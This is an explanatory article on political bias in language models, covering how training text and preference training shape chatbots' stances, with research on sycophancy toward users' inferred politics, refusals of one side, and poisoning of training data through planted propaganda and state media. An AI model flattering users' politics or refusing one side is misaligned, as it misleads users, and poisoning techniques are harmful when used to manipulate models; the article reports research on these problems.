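# Political Bias in Language Models and Whether Developers Should Filter It

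## What political content and political bias mean in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue a passage one word or part of a word at a time. ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI) are chatbots built on such models. People ask them political questions, though estimates of how many people do so depend on how the survey question is asked. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, cites one survey in which 8% of US adults had used AI for election-related information and another in which 40% had.

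Researchers who test chatbots on American political questions have mostly found the answers closer to the left than to the right. This is a political lean, a systematic tendency of a model's answers toward one side of a political dispute. The finding has started an argument about whether companies should correct the lean. The argument is hard to follow without clear definitions, because people use the word "bias" for several different behaviours and judge them against different ideals. Most of the research covers the United States and Europe and uses a left–right scale, so its results may not apply to countries whose politics divide along other lines.

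### How developers build a chatbot, and where politics enters

Language models are trained on text from across the internet. Before training, developers delete duplicates and harmful material from this text and try to improve its coverage of topics and sources, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The choice of newspapers, forums and encyclopedias at this stage determines which political arguments appear in the training data, and how often.

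Pretraining comes next and takes weeks or months. The model learns to predict the next word across the whole collection. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but is not yet an assistant. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with a question about the capital of Germany, as a quiz sheet might.

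Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers requests. The developer first trains it on requests paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning, for which a few thousand examples can be enough. Then the model writes multiple answers to the same request, typically four to nine, and people rank them from best to worst. The developer uses these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as those people would, and adjusts the assistant until its answers score well. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early assistant, on 33,000 requests.

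Political choices enter post-training in two ways. First, companies write rules about what a good answer is (OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution). To write them, they have to decide which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion, and how the assistant should treat a user whose view it has reason to dispute. Second, the people who rank answers apply these rules together with their own judgement.

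The company adds more software around the finished model. A system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation, can include directions for handling political questions. A classifier may block some requests before they reach the model, and another program may change an answer before the user sees it. The user's earlier messages can also alter the reply. Companies disclose only part of this, and Timoneda points out that an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour. A test that finds a political lean in ChatGPT therefore measures the whole system, and its result alone cannot show whether the lean comes from the training text or the company's instructions.

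### Five behaviours that people call bias

At least five behaviours go by the name. The table gives an invented example of each on gun control in the United States.

| Behaviour | Request | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating political text from the training data | A summary of the debate over background checks | Calls the checks "common-sense gun safety" throughout, a campaign phrase, as if it were a plain description |
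| Holding a stance when asked | Whether the government should ban assault-style rifles | States that it should, as the model's own opinion |
| Helping one side more than the other | Two speeches, one for the ban and one against | Three developed paragraphs for the ban, a few bullet points against it |
| Refusing one side | The same two speeches | A full speech against the ban; for the ban, a note that the subject is too divisive |
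| Agreeing with the user | The question about the ban, from a hunter and from a gun-control campaigner | Opposes the ban for the hunter and supports it for the campaigner |

The last of these is sycophancy, which *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines as a tendency to align with a user's stated or implied views instead of giving a neutral or objective view. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also lists five kinds of bias, which only partly overlap with these.

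A chatbot with none of these faults would give the hunter and the campaigner the same substance when asked about the ban. It would explain which weapons such laws usually cover and report that research has not settled their effect on homicide. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, quotes the research organisation RAND as finding the evidence "inconclusive" for both total and firearm homicides. The lobby has its own reasons for quoting this, but the finding is RAND's. The chatbot would then give the best case for each side in terms that side would accept, and leave the choice to the reader.

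When a user asks for a speech against the ban, the speech should be one-sided. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) treats neutrality as a property of the request and the response together. Under its rules, a chatbot that argues a side on request is neutral, and one that declines has failed. If the request rests on a false premise, the answer should correct the premise without overcorrecting. The same text can therefore be a fault in reply to one request and a good answer to another, which is a problem for any test that looks only at answers.

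Models can also differ on one of the five behaviours while being similar on another. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored current models on paired prompts, which are two requests alike except for their political side. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% for even-handedness and Grok 4.3 scored 53%, but they refused at nearly the same rate (8% and 10%), so a company that looked only at refusals would have seen hardly any difference between them.

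Stance and sycophancy are harder to separate. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions and found that all leaned left by default. All six moved right of centre on the most partisan questions when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Some of what looks like a fixed opinion may therefore depend on who the model infers is asking.

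Timoneda offers a compact notation for this. A chatbot's political behaviour is a policy

π(e, s, τ | u, t)

where e records whether the system takes a position at all, s which position it takes, and τ what the answer conveys when it takes none openly. All three can depend on u, the user's apparent politics, and on t, the topic. A fixed stance means that s stays the same for every u. Sycophancy means that s follows u. If e changes with u, the system is refusing some people and answering others, and Timoneda found a case of it: on abortion, Claude gave a position to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and to almost nobody else, while Google's Gemma gave one to no one. (Timoneda counts an informative answer that takes no position as a refusal, which is broader than the usual sense of declining a request.) The notation does not capture unequal quality of help. For that, somebody has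 to lay two answers side by side.

### Why a lean is not yet a bias

Törnberg and Schimmel report that their models' default answers fell closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 57–63% of 1,540 survey questions. This is a measurement, and anyone using the same data and method should get the same number. Calling it political bias adds the claim that the answers should have been different, which requires a standard for what they should have been.

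There is no generally accepted standard of political neutrality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* acknowledges the same about neutrality. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers often report how far a model is from the zero point of a political quiz, or from the spread of public opinion, without anyone having argued that either is neutral. Most complaints about bias are nevertheless based on three candidate standards.

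By one standard, a model is unbiased if its answers sit at the midpoint of public opinion. That midpoint depends on the population chosen, and the same answers could easily be centrist in Sweden and left of centre in the United States. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of nearly 150,000 texts by six models on 107 Swedish issues, in which every model except Grok usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics. The Swedish team used writing tasks and party positions, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel used American questionnaires, so the two results are not directly comparable.

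The second candidate is equal treatment, or even-handedness, which means giving both sides of a dispute the same depth, quality and willingness to help, regardless of where the public stands. The third is accuracy, which means the model should state facts correctly and give each claim the weight the evidence supports, whichever side benefits. Accuracy covers only the factual part of a dispute. Stray and colleagues, for example, distinguish whether climate change is occurring from whether one favours a carbon tax.

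These standards can conflict on a single question, such as whether states should let most people get a licence to carry a concealed handgun. *Gun Policy* (Newport, Neman and Fufunan, 2026), a synthesis of national surveys, finds that a majority or plurality of Americans would allow it, so an answer at the public midpoint would be mildly in favour. Equal treatment would require two cases of the same length and force, with no verdict. Accuracy would require the answer to report the research. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reported "supportive" evidence, its top rating, that shall-issue laws increase firearm violence. (Under such a law the authorities must license any applicant who meets the legal conditions.) Leading with this finding favours opponents of the laws, but omitting it to keep the sides even makes the answer less accurate. Even an accurate answer does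 not settle the question, because a person who regards carrying a gun as a right can accept RAND's finding and still want the licences.

The standards divide differently on background checks. Public opinion and evidence both support the checks, but equal treatment would mean giving half the answer to a position that few Americans hold. Stanford Public Pulse, which published the survey synthesis, describes public support as near-universal. We Are The Mighty, a website for a military readership, reports that RAND finds moderate evidence that checks by licensed dealers reduce firearm homicides.

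Some definitions mix the three. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares an AI-written encyclopedia with the human-written one, takes its standard from Wikipedia, which requires an article to present significant viewpoints in proportion, keep facts apart from opinions and avoid exaggerating fringe views. Stray and colleagues instead propose equal approval. They exclude any response if an alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Of the remaining responses, the neutral one has the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the ratings from the two sides of an issue. A bland refusal may favour neither side and still fail this test, because both sides may dislike it.

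In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) doubt that any definition can be completely neutral. They argue that moderate views are themselves a political position and that silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They conclude that developers can only approximate neutrality. This seems right as philosophy, but it does not make judgements of bias arbitrary. Goldfarb and colleagues had two experts use a written set of rules to judge separately whether responses were neutral. The experts' agreement score was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can apply a written standard fairly consistently, though a different panel might have written different rules.

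### What counts as filtering

Filtering political content is usefully defined as any deliberate step to remove or change it, at any stage. Engineers often use "filter" more narrowly, for software that drops documents from the training text or blocks an output. Under the wider definition, a developer is filtering when it deletes a gun forum from the pretraining text. Anthropic is filtering when it rewards Claude, in post-training, for discussing gun control without offering a personal opinion, and a company is filtering when it uses a system prompt to tell the model to give both sides of every dispute.

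Filtering is a deliberate change to a model's political lean, in any direction. Gab, a conservative social media company, offers a chatbot, Arya, that gave conservative answers to almost every question in Brookings' tests. The training that produced those answers was filtering, just as training to remove a lean would be. An assistant can also acquire a lean that nobody chose, if raters happen to prefer answers that favour one party and the reward model learns their preference. Only the attempt to undo such a lean would count as filtering.

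### A short chronology

- **2023:** Hartmann and colleagues give ChatGPT the Political Compass Test, and Santurkar and colleagues compare models' answers with US opinion surveys.
- **2024:** Gemini's historically inaccurate images of Nazis and American founders cause a public row.
- **July 2025:** xAI changes Grok after Elon Musk objects to one of its answers; the White House issues an executive order on "woke AI" in the federal government.
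- **October–November 2025:** OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own tests of political bias.
- **May 2026:** Stray and colleagues release ratings of AI answers by 7,434 Americans.
- **Autumn 2026:** Sweden holds its first parliamentary election since chatbots became part of everyday life.
- **November 2026:** The Algorithms+Elections Project publishes an audit of ChatGPT, run through 160 Americans' own accounts in the days before the midterm elections.

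## How political views enter through the training text

A base model picks up political views the same way it picks up spelling and geography, by learning to predict the next word. At each point in the training text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, without distinguishing facts from opinions.

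Suppose that 100 documents contain the words "The estate tax is", and that 70 continue with "fair" and 30 with "unfair". If the model gives "fair" the probability q and "unfair" the probability 1 − q, its average penalty over these documents is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q = 0.7, so the model does best by matching the proportions in its training text. A chatbot that picks words at random according to their probabilities would answer "fair" 70% of the time, while one that always picks the most likely word would answer "fair" every time. An answer given by a modest majority of the documents can therefore become the only one the chatbot gives.

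Training documents often contain clues about their writers' politics. American opponents of the estate tax often call it the "death tax", so a model learns that a passage using that phrase will probably go on to attack the tax. A base model can therefore continue a conservative column with conservative views and a socialist pamphlet with socialist ones. The share of training documents on each side matters most when the prompt gives few clues about who is writing, as when someone asks a chatbot a question with no other context.

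Researchers can also use prediction error to see which parties' language a base model has learned best. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) measures this error on text from different parties and compares it with how well the finished assistants translate text from the same parties. It builds on work by Lerner and Yvon, who found that assistants translated European Parliament speeches better for the traditional left and right than for the radical left, the far right and the Greens. The parties whose language a model has learned best need not all be on one side of the left–right scale.

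### Counting the political documents

The makers of the leading chatbots do not disclose exactly what their training text contains, so the fullest count of political content comes from open models. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined six datasets used to train the open models OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose models whose training datasets do not overlap, so that a political lean common to all three could not come from a shared dataset.

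The pretraining datasets are too large to classify in full (Dolma 3, the main one for OLMo 3, is about four terabytes), so the team drew random samples of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of four other datasets. They used all of the smallest dataset. They excluded code, mathematics and documents that a language detector did not recognise as English.

Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. If one model chose a side and the other chose neutral, the document counted for that side. If they chose opposite sides, the document got Gemma's label. The instructions defined the sides in American terms, with left meaning Democratic or progressive and right meaning Republican or conservative. "Neutral" covered everything else, from centrist editorials to non-political texts.

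| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT set | Instruction tuning, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
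| DPO set | Preference training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

(DPO, direct preference optimisation, trains an assistant on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.)

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets, but political documents of either kind are rare, averaging 5.4% of the pretraining samples and about 2.5% of the post-training samples. The high ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in the instruction-tuning set comes mostly from a shortage of right-leaning text. Its left-leaning share is lower than in any pretraining set, but its right-leaning share is lower still, at about one document in 280.

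Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also cover partly different topics. Both cover the federal government, climate and China. Left-leaning documents are more often about racial and LGBTQ minorities, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones are more often about taxes, Christianity, gun laws and policing.

The reliability of these counts depends on the classifier. The team tested it on 2,923 American news articles that people had already rated, and it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 political documents from Dolma, it found 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. Because it misses more on the left, Ceron and colleagues think they may have underestimated the left-leaning share.

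False positives could matter more, since the classifier also labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as left or right. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because it labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political. But neutral documents make up so much of the dataset that mislabelling 2% of them would account for nearly a third of that 6%. Nobody knows how these errors would divide between left and right, so the exact ratios are less certain than their narrow sampling margins suggest.

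A count by publisher also leans left, like the classifier's results. Left-leaning American news outlets supply 1.09% of the documents in Dolma 3, and right-leaning outlets supply 0.20%. The method is crude, because an outlet counts as left-leaning if even slightly more of its articles lean left than right, and 74 of the 94 listed outlets meet that test. Still, the imbalance is larger among the documents than among the outlets.

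### From documents to stances

A left–right label does not show what a document argues for. Ceron and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, mark whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as expanded environmental protection, an expanded welfare state, restrictive migration policy, and law and order. They summarised each dataset's stance on a policy as

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

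where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. The result is 1 if every document with a position is in favour, −1 if every one is against, and 0 if they divide evenly. In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported expanded environmental protection and 217 opposed it:

(839 − 217) / (839 + 217) = 622 / 1,056 ≈ 0.59

On law and order, 705 documents were in favour and 919 against, for a score of −0.13. The text leans strongly towards environmental protection and mildly against tougher policing. The formula leaves out neutral documents and the amount of text, so eight documents in favour and two against would score the same as 8,000 in favour and 2,000 against.

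The labels are more reliable for some policies than for others. Two people who labeled 200 documents by hand agreed closely on environmental protection (an agreement score of 0.89 out of 1) but only moderately on restrictive financial policy (0.48). GPT-5.4-mini's precision, the share of its labels that matched the human ones, ranged from 86% on migration to 69% on law and order.

To get comparable scores for the models, the team used 239 statements from seven European countries' voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters to parties. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for the welfare state. The team reworded each statement, varied the instructions and repeated the question until they had 2,160 answers per statement. They then averaged the answers for each policy on the same scale from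 −1 to 1.

The models tended to support the same policies as their training text. Across the eight policies, the correlation between a model's stances and its dataset's averaged 0.88 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). It was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and its correlation was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The comparison of base and post-trained models uses only OLMo 3, because no other model has published data for every stage. The base model's stances correlated at 0.92 with Dolma 3 and 0.91 with Dolmino 3. The model's stances correlated at 0.96 with the instruction-tuning set after instruction tuning, and at 0.93 with the preference set after preference training. The direction of its stances stayed the same throughout, but the base model expressed them more weakly, partly because base models are bad at following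 instructions to agree or disagree.

The post-training text was also more one-sided than the pretraining text. The difference was significant on five of the eight policies for the instruction-tuning set and on three for the preference set. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between text and model already exists after pretraining.

### How much the correlation can show

Ceron and colleagues say they have found an association and have not shown that changing the text would change the model. Their caution is justified, because each correlation is based on eight data points and so has a wide margin of error. For Falcon 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

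A more serious problem is that the datasets express nearly the same political views. The stances of the four pretraining sets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and The Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2's answers would therefore match The Pile about as well as they match RefinedWeb, its actual training set. Although the datasets have no documents in common, their views are too similar to tell which text shaped which model.

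The correlation also doesn't compare how strong the stances are in the text and the model. If every stance were half as strong in the model as in its text, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. A correlation of 0.88 therefore shows that policies scoring relatively high or low in the text tend to do the same in the model, but it doesn't show whether the text explains the size of the model's lean.

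Using language models to label the documents is another possible source of error. If GPT-5.4-mini tends to rate progressive assumptions as neutral, or conservative ones as more opinionated than they are, the stance scores will reflect that error. The human checks limit this problem but are small. All the text and questions were in English, so the results provide little evidence about models whose political views come from text in other languages.

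Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used narrower American questions, comparing models' views on 32 Supreme Court cases with those of survey respondents and with the models' training text. According to Ceron and colleagues, the models' views correlated strongly with the training text. This makes it less likely that the pattern depends on one set of policy categories, but it is again a correlation.

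### Experiments that change the text

Stronger evidence comes from giving copies of one model different political text and comparing the results. In an early example, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining copies of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or the discussion site Reddit. They then scored the models on the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to measure views on a social and an economic scale, each running from −10 to 10.

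The models generally shifted towards the political leaning of the text they were further trained on. RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after it trained on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On the social scale, RoBERTa moved 1.60 points on average after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after training on news. Training it on more text, or for more passes through the same text, did not move it to the extremes.

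The shifts also affected the models' judgments when Feng and colleagues adapted them to detect misinformation. The models trained on left-leaning text were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and those trained on right-leaning text did the opposite. These models were small and could not hold a conversation, so the size of the effects may be different in current chatbots.

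Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, further trained copies of two Qwen3 models on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions of 52,304 articles that appear in both. Grokipedia is xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Simulated users with left-wing or right-wing values then argued with each model for five turns, and other language models judged whether the model had accepted the user's argument.

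After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users' arguments. After training on Grokipedia, it favoured right-wing users by 1.2 points. The larger model favoured left-wing users by 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and by 0.1 after training on Grokipedia. The comparison adjusts for which side of the question the user was defending, so agreement with left-wing positions doesn't fully explain the gap.

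This is good evidence that the text caused the difference, because everything else stayed the same. It is less clear which feature of the text was responsible, since Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia in authorship and style as well as in politics. Elbouanani and colleagues also started from existing models, so they showed that text added later can remove a lean, but not how the lean arose.

Training text can shift a model's political views without being openly political. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers. One version of the answers favoured free markets and another leaned left, but neither mentioned parties or politicians. The model's answers then shifted on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. On a 0-to-1 scale of political lean, the average shift on topics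 outside economics was 0.19 to the right for the free-market version and 0.17 to the left for the other.

Fifty answers about workplace problems, written in the style of a human resources consultant with an interest in diversity, moved the model left by 0.15. Most people would not call such text political, so a count of political documents could easily miss it. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person wrote the answers and responds as that person would on other subjects. That explanation would fit the way a base model uses a phrase like "death tax" to predict what comes next, though they have not established the cause.

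Training GPT-4.1 on "balanced" economics answers moved it to the right of where it began. The researchers took this to mean that balanced economics still carries right-leaning associations. It could equally mean that the original model was to the left of what they considered balanced.

The effects vary a good deal between models and training setups. On Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When the training data included an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, GPT-4.1 kept about half of its leftward shift and much less of its rightward one. A developer's normal training data is far more varied than 200 answers on one subject, so it would probably dilute such effects further.

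None of these three experiments trained a model from scratch. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) did so with small models in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They found that text planted to favour one brand over another clearly shifted the base models, but little of the shift remained in the larger ones after post-training. Their post-training data contained none of the planted text, whereas OLMo 3's post-training data lean the same way as its pretraining data. The later text may therefore do as much as the earlier text to keep OLMo 3's stances steady from stage to stage.

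### State media in the training text

Governments can influence training text without trying to, by filling the web with their own version of events. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this in China in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and 198,872 more from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long stretches of the same wording.

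About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. That is about 41 times as many documents as come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of this material.

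Commercial models seem to have learned from state-media text too. When Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of a distinctive state-media phrase, the models completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

To test the effect, the team continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its original training text, and then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were almost 80% of the time more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles the model answered that China is a democratic country.

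The team repeated the test with unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and with a random sample of other Chinese web text. Both also made the answers more favourable, but less than the scripts did. Part of the effect therefore comes from Chinese-language text in general, and part from the government's wording. The effect outlasted post-training, unlike most of the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models. This may be because the post-training was in English and the questions were in Chinese.

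The evidence for commercial models is indirect. These models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose languages are each spoken mainly in that country, models asked in the local language also tend to favour the government more where the press is less free. National pride or cultural differences could produce some of this pattern, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive on its own. Together with the Llama 2 experiment, though, these findings make a strong case that state media affect the answers people get.

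State media could influence models most in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a dataset of 118 million state-media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data for Uyghur.

### Sites aimed at AI training

China's state media wrote for Chinese readers, but the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, may be publishing text for language models to train on. The network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Investigators cited in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and concluded that its main purpose was apparently to flood training data. Some researchers call this "LLM grooming".

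According to The Decoder, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated false claims in 33% of cases. This shows that the network's stories can reach users, but does little to show that they do so through training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as referring to the chatbots' "retrieved data", and a chatbot that finds a partisan page by live search can repeat it without having trained on it.

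Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of grooming. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Pulse Z quotes four academics who give the same figures and add that most of the references served to debunk the content. The references clustered in subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered, which suggests that the chatbots used these sites because better sources were scarce.

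Both tests were small, and they measured different things. NewsGuard asked only about stories the network was known to have spread, so its 33% is closer to a worst case than to what a typical user would see. The clustering in thinly covered subjects fits the academics' explanation better than it fits successful grooming. But none of these researchers looked for the network's articles in training data, as Waight and colleagues did for China, so it remains unknown whether the articles have shifted any model through its training.

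The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training text. Part of their reasoning would hold even if the text planted by the Pravda network had no effect on models. Russian law suppresses writing that contradicts the official account of subjects such as LGBT rights, so the Russian-language web is one-sided on those subjects even without planted propaganda.

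## How training on human preferences shifts a model's politics

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it largely determines how an assistant responds to a direct question. Most developers do not intend to make their assistants partisan, but researchers have found that post-trained models often lean further left than the base models they were built from, and have proposed several explanations.

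### Where politics can enter at each step

Suppose a developer is training an assistant to answer whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Staff, contractors or another model first write example answers, deciding which arguments to lead with, which sources to cite and whether to give a verdict. It doesn't take many examples to shift the model's politics. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) used modest amounts of politically one-sided text to move models to chosen places on the political spectrum.

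When raters compare the assistant's answers, one who favours a higher minimum wage may find an answer that supports it clearer or more helpful, without intending to judge the policy. Some developers instead have another language model compare the answers against written principles. The political views of the people who wrote the principles then matter more, as does any political bias in the rating model.

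*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) tested the effect of raters' politics. In each run, two copies of one base model trained on the same questions and candidate answers, and only the political make-up of the feedback differed. The copies diverged in all three model families, and stronger training on the feedback widened the gap. The experiment did not include pairs trained on identical feedback, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the gap, but chance would not explain why the political ordering was consistent across runs.

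Whether raters' politics is a problem depends on what the company wants raters to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who apply the researchers' judgement, raters who supply evidence, and raters with the authority to decide how the assistant should behave. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this training.) Raters' personal politics is a source of error if a company wants them to apply its own rules, but a company that wants them to decide on the public's behalf needs raters who resemble the public.

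Even changing the raters for reasons unrelated to politics can alter the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

The developer then trains a reward model to predict the raters' choices. A common formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

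P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where r is the reward model's score for an answer. Suppose A supports raising the minimum wage, B opposes it, and raters choose A 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant towards high-scoring answers, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. In the idealised case,

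new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(β × [r(A) − r(B)])

where β sets how strongly training pursues the score. If the assistant starts with even odds and β is 1, it will give answer A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 5, it will give answer A 88% of the time. A modest majority among raters can therefore become a nearly uniform answer. If the raters had no preference, the odds would stay where the earlier stages left them, and any existing lean would survive.

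The reward model can also introduce a lean of its own, because developers usually build it from an existing language model and it can inherit that model's biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom", even though the same developer trained both on the same preference data.

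Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points. Training them on identical comparisons narrowed the gap, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. This shows that values carry over from pretraining, but not that party politics does, because a preference for freedom over love is not a position on the left–right scale.

### Early evidence that tuning moved models left

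*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. For each question, it compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The table gives the scores of davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, a later model trained on human feedback.

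| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matched every group in the table less well than the base model did, but the drop was smallest for liberals and the well-off. The base model had matched liberals and conservatives almost equally. The common summary that tuning moved models towards liberal, educated and wealthy people is therefore true only in relative terms.

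The overall fall occurred because the tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas any large group of people is divided. For example, its answers implied over 99% approval of Joe Biden, which is more than real Democrats gave. A high β would produce this kind of sharpening.

OpenAI's tuned models best matched groups that resembled the raters OpenAI had described for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models. AI21's tuned model showed no such shift, so the study is best read as evidence about OpenAI's early models.

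It also left the impression that post-training creates the lean. More recent work makes that less likely. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 already leaned the same way before post-training. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found a very mild left lean in base models by three of its four methods. The fourth, a set of political orientation tests, placed them near the centre. Base models often answer such tests incoherently, and random answers average out to the middle. Rozado had called the results for base models inconclusive for the same reason. Some of the apparent shift may therefore come from tuned models being better at taking tests.

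Post-training also makes models take sides less often. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), instruction tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 unfinished sentences. The base model continued in whatever partisan voice the opening suggested. It called abortion access a right and predicted that Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, would be a disaster. The tuned model described each proposal or listed arguments on both sides.

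Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may be an artefact of tests that force a model to agree or disagree. Test scores may therefore not describe a model's ordinary answers. But Tam's suggestion doesn't explain why models so often choose left-leaning answers when forced to choose, and some users do ask a model to choose. Tam also found that the tuned model still distinguished Republican from Democratic language internally, so training had changed what it wrote more than what it had learned.

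### Reward models trained on facts

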